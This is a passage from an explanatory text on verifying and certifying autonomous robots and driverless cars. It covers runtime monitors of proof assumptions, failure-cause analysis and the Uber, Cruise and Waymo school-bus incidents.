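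The three questions apply to every layer, since each needs a specification, components that can do their job and correct decisions. The framework is mainly useful for making suppliers state what a robot should do in situations its rules don't cover. A simple robot may need very little guidance for these situations. Fisher and colleagues consider the principles layer of a robot vacuum cleaner trivial, because the robot can just switch itself off in an emergency. The hospital robot cannot rely on switching off, because it trapped the patient by doing so in front of a fire exit.

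The principles layer is also the hardest to assess. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing it, and one of their sample principles for a car is to avoid harming people "where possible", which is too vague to check. The robot also has to recognise when a situation is exceptional. If it treats too many situations as exceptional, it will break rules it should have obeyed, so the supplier needs to measure how often that happens.

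To find the missing requirements, Fisher and colleagues suggest looking at how society licenses people for the same work. Assessors should list what a licence tests, which abilities it takes for granted, which laws apply and what assumptions about the operator are built into the equipment. Nobody tests whether a pilot would notice that a wing had come off, but software will not detect this unless somebody designs it to. A hospital may never have told its porters to keep trolleys away from a fire exit during an alarm, because any porter would know. Assessors should use scenarios or formal verification rather than a written exam, since software can store every rule without being able to apply it.

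Regulators also need to specify how much work the system must do. Like the hospital robot that never leaves the pharmacy, an air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, so its specification has to include a minimum amount of traffic.

### Rating a system to choose methods

The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues suggests a way to decide what kind of evidence a system needs. A group of participants scored the workshop's case studies from 0 to 5 on ten criteria: how open the surroundings are, risk, change, software complexity, hardware complexity, perception complexity, regulation, uncertainty, human control, and how quickly a person would have to take over. They also rated how much each system needed properties such as safety, security and fairness.

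Radar plots show the scores, with one axis for each criterion. All the case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change, but their regulation scores ranged from 1 to 5. The idea is to draw a similar plot of what each verification method handles well, then choose a method whose plot has a similar shape. The report does not include plots for the methods, so readers cannot yet make this comparison. It gives only brief examples, such as using a runtime monitor to block dangerous manoeuvres by a high-risk system.

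The group describes the scores as its own subjective assessment, and other people could easily disagree. A supplier might give the hospital's surroundings 2 for openness because they are indoors, while a nurse who knows the corridors at visiting time might give them 4. The shape of a radar plot also depends on the arbitrary order of its axes. The ratings are more useful as a list of topics to discuss than for calculating which method to use. If the supplier and the nurse disagree about openness, they have found an operating condition that somebody needs to specify.

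### What the rules require

Fisher and colleagues distinguish regulations, which an authority imposes, from standards, which give guidance on how to comply. Certification is an independent body's decision that a system complies. A standard becomes binding only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

For a supplier selling in the European Union, the most important change is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks and show that it meets essential health and safety requirements. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people and obstacles that it could endanger. An independent body must assess machines in which self-evolving, machine-learning systems perform safety functions. It is debatable whether that includes a detector that the supplier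 trained once and then left unchanged. The regulation does not set a minimum detection rate or require a proof of the decision program.

ISO 10218:2025, the current international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one on the robot and one on its installation and use in a workplace. The American ANSI/A3 R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, with separate parts for the robots, complete installations and users. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the part on users' responsibilities, published in September, completes the series. These standards are for industry, so a hospital delivery robot falls outside their main scope, although its supplier could use some of their methods.

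Two IEEE documents deal with autonomy directly. IEEE (2024) published standard 7009 on fail-safe mechanisms, which would be relevant to the requirement that a trapped robot release its wheels. P2817, a guide to verifying autonomous systems, has a wider scope, but IEEE still lists it as a draft. In June, *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) described it as "approaching completion" after six years.

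| Document | Status | Questions it mainly addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, due to apply from January 2027 | Goal specification, through the risk assessment; component capability |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Component capability, especially of safety functions |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Series completed in September 2026 | Component capability and conditions of use |
| IEEE 7009-2024 | Published | Specification and design of fallback behaviour |
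| IEEE P2817 | Draft | All three |

P2817 is a guide to writing specifications, verifying components and whole systems, and providing evidence for certification. Users design their own process to suit their needs and resources, so two suppliers could both follow the guide and produce very different evidence. Farrell and colleagues consider existing standards poorly suited to systems that learn and adapt. For now, a supplier can comply with the rules that apply to its robot without proving that the robot's decisions are correct, so a hospital that wants this proof should ask for it in the contract.

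### Questions for an assessor

1. Would a robot that does nothing pass? If so, a requirement is missing.
2. Who outside the supplier's team reviewed the requirements, and what did they change? A review that changed nothing may have been a formality.
3. Which version of the robot produced each result? The supplier should be able to match every test and proof to the software and hardware it wants to sell.
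4. Which trials are missing from the record? Ask for the abandoned runs as well as the clean one.
5. What shows that the robot behaves like the model? A proof about a state machine needs separate evidence about the installed program, the sensors and the battery.
6. If all the lower claims are true, could the top claim still be false? Try to describe such a robot, as with the mail robot that satisfies all three battery requirements and rarely delivers anything.
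7. How will anybody find out if an assumption stops being true? The corridor lights may fail a year after the hospital approves the robot.

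## Monitoring the robot in use and finding the cause of a failure

If the corridor lights fail, the detector's test results no longer apply, even though nobody has changed the robot or its assurance case. A runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot while it operates, can report this if it measures the light level and engineers have set a minimum.

Monitors can check requirements or assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse competition in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator, using limits from standards for collaborative robots. This monitor checks a requirement, so when it raises an alarm, the robot is already too close. A monitor that checks an assumption can often give an earlier warning, because the robot may still be behaving safely when the assumption fails.

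### How a monitor checks the assumptions behind a proof

Dennis's *Verifying autonomous systems* describes a way to ensure that the monitor and the proof use the same assumptions. Engineers write the assumptions once, as a trace expression, which is a formal description of the order in which events may occur. They then use this expression in both the proof and the monitor.

Before the robot goes into service, a program turns the trace expression into a model of the surroundings. This model supplies predicates to the decision program while AJPF, the checker for agent programs, searches for violations. Once the robot is in service, a monitor built from the same expression reads the predicates from the real sensors. If the expression allows the latest event, the monitor updates the expression to describe what may come next; otherwise, it reports a violation.

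For example, the hospital's engineers might assume that a fire alarm continues until somebody resets it. After the alarm starts, the expression allows a reset but not a second start. If the monitor receives a second start, either the alarm system works differently from the model or a message was lost. In both cases, the proof no longer covers what the robot is doing.

### The cruise-control experiment

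Dennis tested the method on the cruise-control program whose checking time fell when she restricted the surroundings. The program receives four predicates: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Without restrictions, the checker has to consider all 16 combinations each time the car acts. Dennis assumed that drivers never press both pedals at once and that they accelerate only when it is safe, which leaves ten combinations.

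The property to verify was:

□(B safe ⇒ □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

It means that once the car has believed it is safe to accelerate, it will always return sooner or later to believing either that it is safe or that it is braking. The car must first have believed it was safe because the program brakes when that belief is lost, and a car that never had the belief could not lose it.

| Surroundings | States searched | Time |
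| --- | --- | --- |
| Any combination of predicates | 4,906 | 32 minutes 17 seconds |
| Only combinations that satisfy the assumptions | 1,677 | 8 minutes 22 seconds |

To show what the assumptions could hide, Dennis then removed the program's ability to override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The changed program violated the property in the unrestricted surroundings but still passed under the assumptions, because drivers in the restricted model never accelerate when it is unsafe.

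She ran the changed program in a motorway simulation in which the driver could accelerate at any time. When the driver broke the assumption, the monitor detected it and issued a warning.

This example shows well why a proof with assumptions needs a monitor, but it involved one small program and one deliberate change. It does not show how often such a monitor would raise false alarms, or whether it would warn early enough to prevent a crash. The alarm also does not mean that the car is unsafe, because the same driver would have triggered it with the original program, where the override would have dealt with the problem.

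### What a monitor can miss

Dennis's monitor checks only predicates, so if the hospital robot's detector misses the patient in the wheelchair, *person ahead* stays false and the monitor detects nothing unusual. Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing independent sensors. For instance, the monitor could raise an alarm if something presses the bumper while both *person ahead* and *obstacle ahead* are false, though by then the robot has already hit something.

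A requirement without a deadline is also difficult to monitor. If the hospital requires the robot to reach its charger "eventually", no recording of finite length can prove a violation, because the robot might still get there later. If the hospital sets a ten-minute limit instead, a recording can show that the robot missed it.

A correct monitor can still be too slow. When someone approaches at 1.5 metres per second, the hospital robot has to detect them at least 2.5 metres away. If the monitor needs another half-second to measure their speed, the gap shrinks by 1.25 metres in that time, so the robot has to start tracking them at 3.75 metres. A detector with a range of 2 metres would detect them too late.

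### Using the checks to predict success

Some broken assumptions matter more than others. A wheel that slips slightly may delay a delivery by a few seconds, while a map that puts the ward on the wrong floor will prevent it. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues) describes how a robot can learn from experience which violations affect its chances of success.

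The method has three phases. First, the designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making algorithms and write a checker for each. One checker might test whether sensor readings are steady, and another whether the mapping software keeps a stationary object in the same place. The designers also write progress checkers, which estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. Second, the robot records the checkers' results over time during the task and converts them into a list of numbers. Third, it takes an estimate of its performance under normal conditions, adjusts it using similar lists from earlier runs, and compares the result with a required standard.

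In a simplified example, the hospital robot normally takes 300 seconds to make a delivery and has a limit of 600. Today its checkers report slipping wheels and a crowded corridor. The three most similar earlier runs took 200, 260 and 380 seconds longer than normal, an average of 280, so the predicted time is 580 seconds, just within the limit. With the same three delays, today's delivery would take 500, 560 or 680 seconds. Two of these times are within the limit, which suggests a success rate of roughly two in three. Three runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result might be enough reason to send a porter with an urgent medicine instead.

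Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation robots and a real robot that arranged coloured blocks on a table. In some trials they changed the surroundings or the robot's hardware partway through. They report that the robots predicted their performance accurately in all three settings.

The method needs experience of similar runs, so it has nothing to draw on when a robot first drives on a wet floor. It also covers only the assumptions that somebody listed, and it takes the performance standard as given. If the standard covers only delivery times, the hospital robot could correctly predict an on-time delivery while parked in front of a fire exit. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that designers could put the same effort into making the robot better at its task. Their approach seems most worthwhile where failure has serious consequences and the robot can still decline the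 task or ask for help.

### Deciding what to do after an alarm

Unlike a shield, which replaces an unsafe action, a monitor only reports a problem. *Verifying autonomous systems* lists three possible responses: record the violation for later analysis, hand control to a person, or enter a fail-safe mode. The best response depends on the situation, so engineers have to specify it separately.

Recording the violation is enough only if the robot can safely continue. Handing control to a person works only if they are paying attention, understand the situation and have time to act. A fail-safe mode that stops the robot can create a new danger, as it did for the patient at the fire exit. A car that stops in a traffic lane may avoid hitting anything but still block an ambulance. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a photograph of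 a driverless car halted on a San Francisco road during a power cut in December 2025.

Another option is to restrict where or when the robot works. In April 2026, an empty driverless taxi operated by Alphabet's Waymo encountered an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported that the software might slow for standing water and then drive into it. While Waymo developed a permanent remedy, it narrowed the cars' operational design domain by tightening weather restrictions and updating maps, rather than withdrawing the whole service.

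Leahy and colleagues point out a difficulty with this response, which is that the robot needs to distinguish between leaving the conditions it was designed for and having a wrong model of those conditions. If the hospital robot enters a dark corridor, it has left its operational design domain and can turn back. If cleaners have polished the floor so that the brakes work less well, the corridor may still satisfy every written condition. Turning back does not help then, because the robot's model of its own braking is wrong throughout the building.

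Leahy and colleagues suggest that robots could eventually update their own verification. The stopping proof gives a simple example. Suppose a monitor finds that the robot now needs 0.7 metres to brake from 1 metre per second, instead of 0.5. Braking then takes 1.4 seconds. With the detector's 0.2-second delay, the robot travels 0.9 metres before it stops, while an approaching person walks up to 1.6 metres. Together they could cover 2.5 metres, more than the 2 metres available. If the robot limits its speed to 0.8 metres per second, the total falls to 1.93 metres and the proof holds again.

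The robot can recalculate the limit only because engineers wrote down the proof and its assumptions. They would also have to verify the program that does this, and check that slowing down does not violate another requirement, such as clearing an exit within 10 seconds.

### A procedure for finding the cause

After a failure, investigators need a log of what the sensors measured, which predicates or objects the software reported, what it decided and how the robot moved. They also need the exact software version. With these, they can take the three questions in turn:

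1. Replay the log with correct perception. Investigators work out what was really there, correct the robot's information and run the decision program again. If it now makes an acceptable choice, false information contributed to the failure.
2. Compare the choice with the specification. Given the information the robot actually had, did it do what the specification required? If not, the decision logic is faulty. Investigators should repeat the comparison for the choice in the replay, because wrong information may have hidden a second fault.
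3. Ask whether the specified action was wanted. If the robot followed its specification and people still object to the result, somebody has to change the specification.

For the blocked fire exit, replaying the incident with correct perception distinguishes the three explanations. If the robot stops earlier, the detector contributed to the failure. If it still drives on, its priorities are wrong. If it stops in the same place as before, it already had the right information and followed its rules, so the hospital has to decide whether it wants the robot to stop there.

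Investigators should complete all three steps even if they find a fault immediately. A robot with a repaired detector might stop for the patient and still block the door. Investigators should also compare the robot's commands with its movement, since a correct command to stop does not help if the brakes fail.

Once the program makes a different choice in a replay, the rest of the log no longer describes what would have happened, so investigators need a simulation and have to guess how people would have reacted. An end-to-end policy may have no separate perception result to correct. If nobody wrote a specification, investigators must decide what the robot should have done before they can carry out the second step.

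### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, established the following sequence:

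| Time before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The system first detected the pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

The car was travelling at 45 mph and was roughly 110 metres away when it detected the woman. The system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. This was a failure of component capability, although the sensors had detected her in good time.

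A design choice made the failure worse. By the time the system recognised the danger, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking if that would only reduce the force of a collision, and to rely on the operator instead. By a rough calculation, braking hard from 0.2 seconds after the system recognised the danger would have about halved the speed of impact. The system followed its design when it did not brake, so the fault at that moment was in the specification.

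The specification also affected perception. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". We cannot expect a component team to measure how well the system predicts the paths of people who cross away from crosswalks unless someone requires the team to do so.

The operator, who was the fallback, also failed to prevent the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, had disabled Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and rarely checked recordings of its operators. The NTSB also found that the pedestrian had crossed unsafely and in violation of state law.

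Afterwards, Uber restored the second operator, made Volvo's safety functions available during automated driving and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It told the investigators that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests the changes would have helped, but because Uber had changed the system extensively, the test does not show whether the old decision software would have braked in time if only its perception had been corrected.

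### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet beneath it as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned two reviews. The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the system failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. These errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop.

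If that account is right, the car would have stayed still in a replay with correct information, which suggests that a component's capability was at fault. But the fallback rule to pull over also needs examining. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision between vehicles but dangerous if somebody may be under the car. Even with the same faulty perception, a safer rule would have kept the car still after a possible collision with a person until someone confirmed that the area underneath was clear. The evidence supports repairing both the perception and the rule, and does not show that either alone was the cause. The first collision was a separate event, which began with the other driver.

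Cruise (2024) filed a report with a California regulator in which the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities about a crash. Before Cruise met with officials the day after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise played or tried to play the full video in the meetings, but staff did not point out the dragging, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and it did not assess the safety of the cars.

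California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the car's second movement. A safety recall followed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff. A company can use a log to find a fault quickly, but outside investigators can act on the log only if the company shows them the relevant part of it.

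### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Starting in September 2025, several Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release dated 20 August |
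| 22 September | First known incident |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a software fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new query into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the first incidents. The cars had a function to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

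By this account, two faults combined. The prediction was wrong, so replaying the incidents with correct predictions should have kept the cars in place. But the decision logic was wrong too. Even a car that really is in the way must wait until the bus has switched off its signals, and the software put clearing the way first. The rule resembles the one that keeps the hospital robot stopped:

□((bus signalling ∧ stopped) ⇒ ○(stopped ∨ ¬bus signalling))

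According to Waymo, the priority function existed before August without causing this behaviour, so the earlier predictions had apparently kept the fault from showing. Similarly, Dennis's changed cruise-control program passed because the combination of conditions that caused trouble never occurred in its restricted surroundings. A model checker that allowed *bus signalling* and *in the way* to be true together could have exposed the wrong priority before the update did.

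Waymo's software fix for illegal school bus passing made its cars prioritize staying stopped over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and, according to NHTSA, asked the company to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo declined because it believed the fix was sufficient.

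In the 12 January incident, the car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

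In this case, a person gave the car the false information. If the specification required the car to accept the answer, its decision was correct and the rule needs review, because one mistaken reply should perhaps not be enough to override signals that the car has detected. The published findings do not include what the car's sensors were reporting when it moved off, so we cannot tell from them whether the sensor data gave good reason to doubt the answer. The investigation remained open, and Audacy reported that the NTSB had added another Austin incident, from 25 March.

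In November 2026, NHTSA took the latest regulatory step by opening a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

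The later incidents show that the fix did not remove every cause, but their share of the total does not show whether the problem became less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished installing the fix, while the later incidents could have accumulated over most of a year. If cars had passed 10 buses a month for two months and then 3 a month for nine months, the rate would have fallen by 70%, yet 27 of the 47 incidents would have come after the fix. To measure the change, investigators need to know how often Waymo cars encountered signalling buses in each period.

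They need the same figure to compare Waymo with human drivers, who, according to School Bus Fleet, commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of violations. To find the causes, they have to examine the later incidents one by one, because the total would not distinguish a car that overlooked the stop arm from one that detected it and drove on, or from one that followed a wrong answer from Michigan.
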